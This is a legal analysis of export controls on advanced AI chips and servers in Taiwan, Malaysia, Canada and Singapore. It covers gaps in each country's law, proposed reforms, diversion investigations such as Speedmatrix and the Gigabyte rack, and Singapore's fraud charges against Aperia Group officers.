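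Goods that only pass through Taiwan come under a narrower rule. Certain listed goods bound for a restricted area may not transit Taiwan, change carriers there or enter its bonded warehouses or free trade zones without authorisation. Customs can detain them, and the ministry may confiscate them.

The Act also covers listed goods that importers bring into Taiwan for one declared user and then give to another. An unauthorised change of use or user is a crime if it serves weapons production, and otherwise brings only an administrative penalty. The ministry's English translation appears to set both a prison term and a fine for changing the use or user to weapons production, because it leaves out a "not" that is in the Chinese text, 總統府's *貿易法增訂第十七條之一條文；並修正第十五條、第十七條及第二十七條至第二十八條條文* (2019). A company that imported listed servers for a data centre in Taiwan and let another commercial user have them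 without authorisation would thus face only administrative penalties under this part of the Act.

The ministry's notice, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), lists China as a restricted area along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. But the restriction on China covers only twelve classes of equipment for processing semiconductor wafers, such as etching machines, ion implanters and lithography equipment. Under the notice, exporters of any other listed item to China follow the rules for unrestricted areas. This was still the case in November 2026, according to 許 (2026) in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster.

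China was once restricted more broadly. *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) describes a ministry proposal to treat China as an ordinary destination for everything except wafer equipment. Sending listed goods to a restricted area without a permit already carried up to five years in prison, so the change decriminalised most unlicensed exports to China.

In June 2026 the head of the trade administration told legislators that the exception for wafer equipment was meant to protect Taiwan's competitive advantage, according to *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, added that Taiwanese companies used to send chips to China for assembly into products for the American market. They wanted that trade to continue without helping China learn to make advanced wafers.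 The rules were designed to stop China from making chips, at a time when hardly anyone worried about China buying them.

The table shows how the current rules would apply to four exports made without a permit, assuming that Taiwan's entry for computers matches Wassenaar's and that no catch-all rule applies.

| Export without a permit | Listed? | Restricted destination? | Consequence under the Act |
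|---|---|---|---|
| Etching machine to China | Yes | Yes | Up to five years in prison |
| Eight-GPU H100 server to Iran | Yes | Yes | Up to five years in prison |
| Eight-GPU H100 server to China | Yes | No | Fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, or trading penalties |
| Eight-GPU B300 server to China | Not as a computer | No | None, unless another entry covers it |

The last two rows explain why Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) could report in June that Taiwan did not consider unauthorised AI chip exports to China a crime. They also explain why prosecutors in the B300 case relied on other offences, such as forgery.

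Another weakness is that Article 27 does not mention attempts, which Taiwanese criminal law punishes only where a statute provides for it. If customs officers stop a server at the dock, its owner may therefore not have committed the export offence, even if the server was listed and bound for a restricted area. The legislature's legal bureau argued in July 2026 that the controls should apply earlier, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前* (2026).

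### The ministry's plan: a longer list

Taiwan's economy ministry wants to use its existing powers. The minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in an interview on 12 October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge semiconductors to the controlled list, and that shipping them to China would then be a criminal offence under the Foreign Trade Act. He would not say when the change would happen, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

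To make it a crime to export AI servers to China without a licence, the ministry would have to add the servers to its control list and restrict China as a destination for them, as it does for wafer equipment. If it only added them to the list, an unlicensed export of a B300 server to China, which now carries no penalty, would carry a fine. Article 13 lets the ministry make both changes by notice, without a vote in the legislature.

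Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs has not published the technical wording of the controls. In June, TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that they would cover AI chips above a set level of computing power. A threshold based on total processing performance (TPP) would cover the B300, but one based on adjusted peak performance (APP) would repeat the earlier mistake of missing such chips.

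The ministry can issue a notice fairly quickly. It reviews its lists every year, and Taipei Times (2025) describes a 60-day preview for industry comment before the final version. In February 2026 the ministry added high-end 3D printing, quantum computing and a process technology for the newest type of transistor, according to 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級*. It could evidently have added AI chips then if the government had been ready.

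Taiwanese manufacturers mostly build servers to order, and the ministry said in November that the American customer who placed the order applies for any US licence, as 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026) reports. If Taiwan listed the servers, the exporter in Taiwan would also need a Taiwanese permit and could no longer leave licensing mainly to the customer.

The ministry cannot raise the penalties by notice, because the legislature set them in the Act. It also cannot add a new kind of conduct to Article 27, which punishes transport "to restricted regions" and does not mention detours. If a trader declares Malaysia as the destination but plans from the start to send the server on to China, a court could reasonably treat the whole journey as an export to China. The trader would argue that he exported it to Malaysia, and the text gives that argument some support.

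### The lawmakers' plan: a new offence

Chung and other legislators have proposed two articles that would put the controls into the Act itself, according to 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸*. Article 13-2 would forbid unlicensed exports to China of specified integrated circuits and of key materials, components and manufacturing equipment for semiconductor wafers. It would also cover exports to countries, companies or people that China controls or directs, or that help it evade the controls. The ministry would publish the list.

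Article 27-3 would set a prison term of up to ten years, and a court could add a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. The same penalties would apply to anyone who gets the goods to China by transshipment, resale or another indirect route through a third place, and the state would confiscate the proceeds.

The clause on third places is the most useful part for diversion cases because it largely removes the argument about Malaysia. But Taiwan's Criminal Code generally applies to its nationals' crimes abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and the draft sets a ten-year maximum but no such minimum. If a Taiwanese trader exported servers to Malaysia in good faith and decided only there, months later, to sell them to a Chinese buyer, Taiwan would probably have no case unless some of the later conduct took place in Taiwan.

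The minister's plan names AI servers, but the legislators' text refers to integrated circuits. Defence lawyers would argue that the text doesn't cover servers, because a server contains integrated circuits but is not one. The published list would need to state explicitly that it includes computers containing the specified chips, as the US does with 4A090.

### The hearing of 2 November 2026

Nobody at the legislature's hearing seems to have defended the existing gap. The disagreement was mostly about how to close it.

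Lin favoured a wider notice. He thought Article 13 already gives the ministry the power it needs, so a separate Article 13-2 would duplicate it, and any amendments should go into the existing article. He suggested that the ministry publish a special list of high-tech goods for China. According to 許's report, other scholars at the hearing also thought notices were more flexible. Wang Guo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, wanted rules that could respond faster to changes in the supply chain. That favours controlling chips by notice, but he also wanted heavier penalties, which require a change in the law.

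The figures strongly support heavier penalties. 呂 reports that Lin compared the present fines with the American case involving Super Micro, in which a nominal buyer in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers. A single maximum fine, now about $92,500, would equal $37 per million dollars of those sales, and the proposed maximum of NT$10 million would equal about $123. A prosecutor could charge several shipments separately, and a prison term deters people in a way fines do not, but Lin's suggestion of tying fines to the value of the goods makes more sense than either fixed amount. Wang agreed that penalties should rise, provided they stayed proportionate.

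Lin also wanted the law to cover software and technology. The Foreign Trade Act is mainly about goods, but an engineer can export a chip design by email. The government controls some technology by copying international lists, and Lin warned that this might exceed its authority under the Act. A court would take that objection seriously in a criminal case, because it could hardly imprison a defendant under a notice that the ministry had no power to issue.

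Several lawyers at the hearing asked for objective, predictable rules so that law-abiding companies would not run unnecessary risks, according to 聯合新聞網's *經部擴大管制晶片輸陸*. Three representatives of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, attended but did not speak. The ministry leaned towards using its existing powers, according to the same report, starting with advanced chips and computing and leaving machine tools for later.

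In its written report, the ministry also said it aimed to keep Taiwan's export rules consistent with American ones, as Taiwan had committed to do in its trade agreement with the United States. The lawyers had asked for predictability, and a notice that set its own total processing performance (TPP) threshold would give them more of it than one that referred to whatever the US controls at the time.

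Some of the doubts were about enforcement. Liu Meng-chun, also of the Chung-Hua Institution, told United Daily News before the hearing that controls on chip exports could only be a best effort, and that he saw the amendment partly as a statement of policy. He expected it to cover high-end chips, about a quarter of all types. The ministry conceded that chips are small, valuable and hard to intercept, and that a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without importing anything. A list of controlled goods can't prevent such rentals, but that is little reason to leave physical exports unpunished.

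The ministry's notice and the legislators' bill can work together. A notice could make unlicensed exports of AI servers to China a crime within months, punishable by up to five years in prison. The legislature could then raise the maximum sentence, tie fines to the value of the goods and extend the offence to exports routed through third countries. The ministry has said it respects the legislators' proposal, so there is no obvious political conflict.

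Taiwan had adopted neither by early December 2026. The ministry said it was still studying wider controls on high-end chips and talking to industry, according to 聯合新聞網's *經濟部：研議擴大高階晶片等出口管制配套作法*. It had held 18 information sessions for companies during the year, and several diversion cases were under judicial investigation.

### Why a new offence cannot reach earlier exports

Any new rules Taiwan adopts will not apply to servers that have already left. Article 1 of its Criminal Code allows punishment only for conduct that was a crime when it happened, and heavier penalties cannot apply retroactively either. The constitutions of Singapore and Malaysia contain similar guarantees. These guarantees are a matter of fairness, because a trader who looked up the rules in 2025 could not have obeyed one that did not yet exist. The Foreign Trade Act is consistent with this principle, since Article 37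 generally brings amendments into force on the day the government promulgates them.

The same bar applies if the ministry changes only its notice. Although Article 27 has been in force for years, a prosecutor cannot apply it to a shipment that left before the ministry listed AI servers. The notice defines two elements of the offence, the goods and the restricted area, and it must cover both when the goods leave.

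Liability depends on the date of the export, not the date of the contract. A company that signed an order in 2025 and ships the servers without a permit after the new notice takes effect commits the offence, even though the order was lawful when it was made. Companies with many unfilled orders will therefore want a transition period.

Someone who exported goods without a licence while they were on the list would probably remain liable after the goods were removed. In Interpretation No. 103 of 1963, Taiwan's constitutional court held that a change to the government's notice of goods covered by a smuggling law did not change the criminal law, so earlier smugglers remained liable. The reasoning fits the Foreign Trade Act well, though the court was interpreting a different statute. If Taiwan lists the B300 in 2027 and drops it in 2030 as outdated, an unlicensed shipment to China in 2028 would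 probably remain a crime.

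## Permit rules for unlisted and foreign-origin chips

Malaysia has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since July 2025 without adding them to its control list. It relies on a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects that they are meant for a prohibited use. Governments have such controls because no list can name everything that might help a weapons programme, and a ministry can apply one to new goods immediately. But a catch-all covers only the uses its text prohibits. Malaysia's is limited to uses connected with weapons of mass destruction, and a server diverted to China may well end up in an ordinary commercial data centre, which the control would not cover.

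### The catch-all in the Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, which became the Strategic Trade Act, requires a permit to export any "strategic item", whatever the buyer plans to do with it. The minister lists these items by an order in the official gazette. Unlisted goods are controlled only if they are connected with a "restricted activity". The term covers any activity that supports the development, production, use or storage of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, as well as taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities.

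Under section 12, an exporter must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice before exporting an unlisted item if he knows or has reason to believe that it will or may be used for a restricted activity, or if the authorities have told him so. The authorities then decide whether to allow the export and may require a permit.

Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* extended this duty to transshipment and transit. It also made enforcement at the border easier than in Taiwan, whose export offence does not cover attempts. In Malaysia, goods count as exported once they have cleared the last customs station on their way out, or once they have been loaded onto a ship or vehicle that is about to leave. The Act also applies to offences committed abroad by people of any nationality, so a trader who arranged an unlawful export from an office in Hong Kong could face trial in Malaysia.

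On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) applied section 12 to AI chips. Under MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025*, anyone who intends to export, tranship or bring in transit chips above certain performance thresholds must notify the ministry 30 days ahead if they know that the chips are intended for a restricted activity, or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are intended for one or likely to end up in one. If the ministry allows the shipment, that person must then apply for a permit and attach a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification of the product.

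A person who fails to give the required notice faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about S$3.1 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are halved for those who did not know they were acting unlawfully. Taiwan's export offence carries at most five years in prison, so Malaysia's law is stricter on paper.

Section 12 punishes a failure to notify, but neither the 2010 text nor the 2017 amendment mentions an exporter who gives notice, is refused and ships anyway. A prosecutor would have to find another offence or persuade the court that the exporter had not really complied with the duty to notify.

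### An H100 and an H20 under the annex

The main item code for chips in the directive's annex is 3U090, and 4U090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips. Seven other codes cover goods that meet the same thresholds but also fit another entry, such as one for encryption. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that 3U090 mirrors 3A090, the American entry for advanced chips. Because 4U090 names computers, a defendant could not argue that a server is exempt because it merely contains chips, as he might under the Taiwanese legislators' draft.

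The thresholds combine total processing performance (TPP) with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with non-planar transistors. The density test makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the TPP limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one.

The directive covers a data-centre chip that meets any one of four tests. The H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H20, the cut-down version for China, has the same area but performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8) and a performance density of about 2.9.

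| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| TPP of at least 4,800? | Yes | No |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92? | Yes | No |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92? | No | No |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92? | No | No |
| Covered by the directive? | Yes | No |

The H20 falls below the third test's threshold by 32 points of TPP and the fourth's by 0.3 of density. Nvidia designed it to fall just below the American limits, which Malaysia later copied. By then, the United States had imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20, based on how fast the chip exchanges data with memory and with other chips. Malaysia's annex has no equivalent, so a trader could send H20 servers from Johor to Shenzhen without any obligation under the directive.

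He might still have a duty under the Act, because section 12 covers any unlisted item, whether or not the ministry has described it in an annex. If he knew the servers were going to a missile laboratory, he would have to give notice even for an H20.

### Must a prosecutor prove suspected weapons use?

The ministry announced the new rule in broader terms than the directive supports. According to MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a press statement of the same day, "all exports, tranships and transits" of such chips now needed a permit. The statement also described section 12, including its knowledge test, but did not explain how a rule with that test could apply to every shipment.

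The ministry's instructions to companies are different again. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to email an assessment form 30 days before shipping any chip that meets the thresholds or whose status they cannot determine. They must do this even if they suspect nothing. The form covers the end user, end use and final destination, and officials then tell them whether a permit is necessary.

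| | Goods | When the exporter must act | What he must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 12 of the Act | Any unlisted item that could serve a restricted activity | The authorities have told him of a weapons-related use, or he knows or has reason to believe there is one | Give 30 days' notice |
| Directive | Chips and computers above the thresholds, from any country | He knows of a weapons-related use or has reasonable grounds to suspect one | Give 30 days' notice, then apply for a permit if the ministry allows the shipment |
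| Press statement | High-performance chips of US origin | Every shipment | Get a permit |
| Industry guideline | Goods above the thresholds, or possibly above them | Every shipment | Submit a form, then get a permit if told to |

Suppose a trader in Penang sells a server with eight H100s to a supermarket chain in Shenzhen, which wants to use it to predict how much milk to order. The press statement requires him to get a permit and the guideline requires him to submit a form, but the directive and the Act don't require him to do anything.

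In a criminal trial, the Act should prevail over a ministry's press statement or form, because neither can widen the offence. The offence is a breach of the duty to notify, and that duty arises only once the exporter learns, or has reason to believe, that the goods may serve a restricted activity. The prosecutor therefore has to prove a suspected weapons connection.

*Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a note by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim, reaches the same conclusion from a plain reading of the directive and the Act, but leaves open whether the ministry will still demand notice in every case. Baker McKenzie also considers a potential weapons link necessary, but could not predict how closely the ministry would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

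The guideline's table of penalties could mislead readers on this point, because it lists up to five years in prison for offences committed "without knowledge". In the Act, that phrase refers to whether the exporter knew that shipping without a permit was unlawful. Ignorance of the permit rule is therefore no defence, but the prosecutor must still prove that the exporter had reason to believe the goods would be used for weapons.

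The government's best counter-argument is that publishing the directive informed every exporter of a possible restricted use. Section 12 also applies when the authorities have informed the exporter of such a use, though the directive leaves this ground out. But the Act already defines unlisted items as items that may be used in a restricted activity. If a general announcement that AI chips have military uses were enough, this part of section 12 would add almost nothing to the definition, and the ministry could control any product without listing it. A court would probably want something more specific. A letter warning one exporter about one customer would be much stronger evidence that he had been informed, and it would be hard for him to claim that he had no reason for suspicion.

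Prosecutors could also rely on the part of the definition that covers transactions with people engaged in weapons work. The definition makes no exception for recognised nuclear powers, so China's nuclear and missile programmes count. If the buyer was a Chinese institute that also worked on missiles, prosecutors might not have to show that the servers were for missiles. They would still have to show what the exporter knew or had reason to believe about the institute, which is difficult when the named buyer is a new company with a rented office.

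Some goods have an obvious connection to weapons. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025*, issued in September 2025, uses section 12 for items usable in nuclear or missile programmes. The nature of these items alone gives an exporter some reason to be suspicious. An H100 is far more likely to run a chatbot than to be used in a weapons programme, so the evidence has to come from the buyer.

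Malaysia could remove the difficulty by adding the chips to its list of strategic items. The prosecutor would then have to show only that the chips left without a permit, and the defendant's knowledge would affect the level of the penalty. Malaysia amended that list on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive, according to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*. In its press statement, the ministry presented the catch-all as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to list the chips.

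A year later the chips were still unlisted. In a notification of 17 July 2026, which appears in the World Trade Organization's database as *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, Malaysia describes the measure as licensing for unlisted goods and justifies it partly by Resolution 1540, the Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. A defence lawyer could cite that justification as further evidence that the rule is about weapons and not about chips in general.

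### The Speedmatrix investigation

The Malaysian inquiry most likely to raise these questions concerns Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which Singapore's police are also investigating. Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and brought in its own servers. It received more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records reported by the New York Times and cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026). The United States restricts exports of that technology to China, but bringing it into Malaysia requires no permit, and the shipments do not show that anything later left the country.

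Malaysian police began investigating in April 2025, after US allegations that companies were diverting AI chips through the country. They were looking into whether Malaysia was serving as a transit hub and whether local companies were acting as proxies. In November 2026, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said the police were acting under the Strategic Trade Act, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). He said the trade ministry was the lead agency, and the central bank, the tax authority and customs were among the other participants.

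In December 2025, Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and said that MITI, Nvidia and the US Bureau of Industry and Security had inspected its sites over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers.

On 10 November 2026, after new press reports about Megaspeed, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that his ministry had not started investigating Speedmatrix. He said he had received no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law and would assess any credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority, The Rakyat Post reported.

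Three days later the ministry changed its position and announced that it was checking with customs whether any of the chips Speedmatrix had brought in had left Malaysia and, if so, whether lawfully. According to CNA, it promised to check independently, based on Malaysian law and the available evidence. It also denied that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and described its visits to data centres as routine monitoring. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that nothing indicated Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

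These statements are hard to reconcile. When the trade minister said that his ministry had not opened an investigation, the police had been investigating for 19 months. His ministry was leading that inquiry and receiving progress reports from the police, so his answer omitted a lot, even though he was asked about one company and the inquiry may have been about diversion through Malaysia in general. His answer also suggested that Malaysia was waiting for others to supply the evidence, although the ministry could examine Malaysian customs records without a foreign request.

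The checks were still under way on 24 November, and no charge had followed by early December. Meanwhile, the United States blacklisted the Malaysian companies Speedmatrix and MSFusion along with five other entities, as *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports. The blacklisting restricts their access to American technology but is not evidence of an offence under Malaysian law.

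Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that the country had not approved the shipments in question, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. If servers did leave, his statement would help prove that they left without a permit, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the exporter needed one.

For any servers that left before 14 July 2025, prosecutors can rely only on section 12 itself, which was already in force, and have to prove the weapons connection.

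### The rack found in Shanghai

A newer case does not have the problem with dates. In late 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte delivered a GB300 NVL72, a server rack containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to a Malaysian customer as a sample. The rack later turned up in a data centre in Shanghai.

The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers. A company spokesman said on 30 November 2026 that Gigabyte had obtained all necessary export permits and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. Gigabyte did not name the customer, but said it had asked for an explanation and would stop supplying the customer if it confirmed a breach. Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai site associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. This may connect the rack to the other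 investigation, but it does not show that Speedmatrix was the buyer.

The rack is much better evidence of diversion than a list of imports, because somebody has found it in China. It is well above the thresholds and reached its buyer after the directive took effect. To convict someone under section 12, a prosecutor would need to show that the rack physically entered and left Malaysia, identify who sent it, and show that the sender gave no notice. Customs records could establish most of this.

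The prosecutor would also need evidence that the sender had reason to believe the goods were for a weapons-related use, and a rack in a commercial data centre is little evidence of that. The broken promise to Gigabyte may be easier to prosecute as fraud or a false declaration than as an export offence.

### Does Malaysia lack a law against re-exports?

The Rakyat Post introduced its report on the rack by saying that the Malaysian government "admits it lacks specific laws" against physical re-exports of chips. The article quotes no minister saying this, and what ministers told Parliament suggests otherwise. On 19 November 2026 the deputy trade minister announced that customs and enforcement agencies would help review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Such a review makes sense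 only if some re-exports can be illegal.

Malaysian officials also have no register of chip importers to compare with export declarations, because Malaysia requires no import permit and its data centres have not had to disclose their customers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of the importers so that customs could record the equipment and check whether it later left the country.

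Malaysia has an export offence that it has expressly applied to AI chips, with a maximum of ten years in prison, so the claim that it lacks specific laws is wrong as stated. However, the offence may not cover an export to a commercial user, and officials often cannot tell which servers are missing.

Malaysia's trade minister said on 12 November that the country was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Data centres would have to report their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the digital ministry expects to put a bill before Parliament in 2027. A register of GPUs would help investigators notice that a server was missing,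 but they would still have to prove the same things about its use.

### Canada's control on American goods

Canada has long had the kind of rule that Malaysia's press statement described. Item 5400 of its Export Control List covers goods and technology of US origin. Exporters need a permit for all of them, whatever they are and wherever they are going, according to the Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development's *United States Origin Goods and Technologies*. The requirement does not depend on any connection to weapons, and the same part of the list, as published by Justice Canada, also includes peanut butter bound for the United States.

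In practice, exporters need an individual permit only for exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and any country on a separate list of restricted destinations. A general permit covers exports of the goods to all other countries.

Canada's treatment of Cuba shows that a country can protect another state's export controls without accepting that state's authority over its own trade. Canada rejects the American embargo on Cuba and has forbidden Canadian companies to comply with the parts of it that extend to Canada. It lets them sell Canadian goods to Cuba, but requires an individual Canadian permit to send American goods there, because it does not want to be a route for evading American controls.

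A Canadian prosecutor in such a case must prove that the goods were American, which could be difficult with Nvidia's chips. According to an archived notice from Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, item 5400 excludes US goods that further processing or manufacture abroad has substantially changed or turned into new goods. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan was never of US origin in this sense. Malaysia's press statement raises the same question because it does not define "US origin". The directive avoids the question because, as both law firms point out, it applies to chips from any country.

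Canada's rule is domestic law even though it depends on a chip's foreign origin. Canadian officials decide whether to issue permits, and a Canadian court can convict without finding that anyone broke an American regulation. Malaysia can make the same argument for its directive, so its claim that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls is defensible for prosecutions.

The claim is weaker for permits. Malaysia copied its thresholds from the American rules, and the directive requires applicants to attach a re-export licence from the country of origin. If the United States refuses that licence, the exporter cannot complete the Malaysian application, so the United States has close to a veto. The guideline softens this a little by asking for the US licence only "if applicable", but Malaysian officials would still find it hard to approve a shipment that the United States had just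 refused.

Malaysian ministers went further in late November 2026. The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told the upper house that the government had directed data centres using advanced chips to follow the new American rules, The Rakyat Post reports. The trade minister also said that, under the planned law, companies would have to declare only GPUs "subject to US export controls". If the final law keeps that definition, the US government will determine which chips Malaysian companies have to declare.

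## Fraud on the supplier

A prosecutor can charge a buyer with fraud even if the chips are not on a control list, because the crime is lying to get them. Singapore has charged four people and four companies with fraud, accusing them of lying to Dell, Super Micro or Asus about what would happen to the servers they were buying.

The offence has been in force only since July 2023. It is very broad, because the prosecutor has to prove that the accused lied dishonestly or fraudulently, but not that the supplier believed the lie or lost money by it. No court had reached a verdict in the case by early December 2026, so it is unclear how Singapore's judges will treat a buyer who lied and then paid in full.

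### What section 424B punishes

Section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code makes it a crime to make a false representation "fraudulently or dishonestly" in connection with a contract for goods or services. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. The section also covers people who withhold information they have a legal duty to disclose or abuse a position of financial trust.

If a Singapore company orders ten servers and signs a form naming itself as the end user, although it has already agreed to sell them to a customer in Malaysia, the prosecutor would start with the form. Under the definitions on Singapore Statutes Online, a representation can concern a fact, the law or a person's state of mind, and it is false if it is untrue or misleading. The company's statement that "we will use these servers" was also a statement of what it intended when it signed, and the deal with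 the Malaysian customer shows that this was untrue, though the company might argue that it was only making a prediction.

The person who made the representation must have known that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading. A sales manager may therefore meet this requirement if he signs despite suspecting that his boss already has another buyer.

He must also have acted dishonestly or fraudulently, and the Code defines both terms broadly. A person acts dishonestly if he intends a wrongful gain or loss of property, or if his act is dishonest by the ordinary standards of reasonable and honest people and he knows it. He acts fraudulently if he intends to deceive someone and thereby to gain an advantage or cause a detriment. Getting servers that the supplier would have refused to sell looks like an advantage in the ordinary sense of the word.

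Section 424A punishes the same conduct as section 424B, with the same penalties, but excludes anything "directly connected" with a contract for the supply of goods or services. Section 424B covers the conduct that section 424A excludes, including an end-user statement that a buyer makes to get an order.

Section 424A took effect in January 2020, but the government delayed section 424B until 28 July 2023. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) explains that the government first wanted shoppers to have easier ways to recover small losses, especially on online marketplaces. The earliest statements in the server charges date from November 2023, after section 424B took effect. For a lie told before 28 July 2023, prosecutors would have to use the older offence of cheating.

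### How it differs from cheating

To commit cheating, an offender must deceive someone and so induce him to hand over property, or to do something else that harms him or is likely to. The harm can be to his reputation or his property.

Prosecutors had trouble fitting some financial frauds into this pattern. The ministry's example is the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used in many financial contracts. Banks submitted false figures for it, but it was hard to say who had relied on them. The new sections therefore do not require a deceived victim. *New Penal Code Offence*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes the change as a focus on the offender's culpability instead of the effect on the victim. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act* adds that the lie need not have induced the victim to do anything.

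| | Cheating | Section 424B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prosecutor need a deceived victim? | Yes | No |
| Must the lie have caused the victim to act? | Yes | No |
| Must the lie have been important? | In effect yes, because it must have moved the victim | No |
| Must the victim have lost money? | Not if he handed over property | No |
| Longest prison term | Ten years if he handed over property | 20 years |

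Section 424B applies whether or not the false representation was "material", meaning important enough to affect the other side's decision (third row). In principle, the prosecutor in a server trial could therefore win without evidence that the supplier would have refused the sale had it known the truth. Such evidence would still help, because a buyer who knew that the supplier cared about the end user had a reason to lie.

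The offence carries 20 years in prison even if the lie in the sales contract is unimportant, so the words "dishonestly" and "fraudulently" are almost all that separates criminals from careless traders. Under the Code, an act is not fraudulent if the intended advantage or detriment is so slight that no reasonable person would complain of it. The ministry also says that genuine business mistakes and contractual disputes fall outside the offence. A company that accidentally names the wrong subsidiary should therefore be safe.

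Malaysia still relies on the offence of cheating. If its prosecutors took up the case of the Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai, they would probably need someone from Gigabyte to testify that the company had believed its customer's promise.

### The charges in Singapore

After the anonymous tip-off, the police and Singapore Customs raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025. They arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The police were investigating 22 people and companies at the time.

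Prosecutors charged three men the next day. They accused Alan Wei Zhaolun, the chief executive of Aperia International, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales, of conspiring to defraud a server supplier. They accused Li Ming, a Chinese national, of defrauding a supplier.

Wei and Woon each received a second charge on 6 March. According to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had identified the two suppliers as Dell and Super Micro. The men had allegedly claimed in 2024 that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient. The court kept both men in custody while police continued to examine 42 phones, laptops and other computers.

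More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell between November 2023 and February 2025 by falsely claiming that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) identifies the supplier in her case as the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V. The alleged lie therefore reached a business in Singapore, which makes it easier for prosecutors to show that the offence took place there.

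In July 2026, prosecutors named Asus as a third supplier and charged companies in the case for the first time, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Wei, Woon and Lim were key officers of Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II), which the police call the Aperia Group. The three allegedly told suppliers that one of these companies would be the end user. The police say they did so in their capacity as officers, which is why the companies also face charges.

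Li's alleged conduct was separate. The police say he controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life and communicated with Super Micro on its behalf twice in November 2023. He allegedly said that he was one of the company's employees and that it would hold the servers and lease them to other companies.

The number of charges against each Aperia company comes from The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

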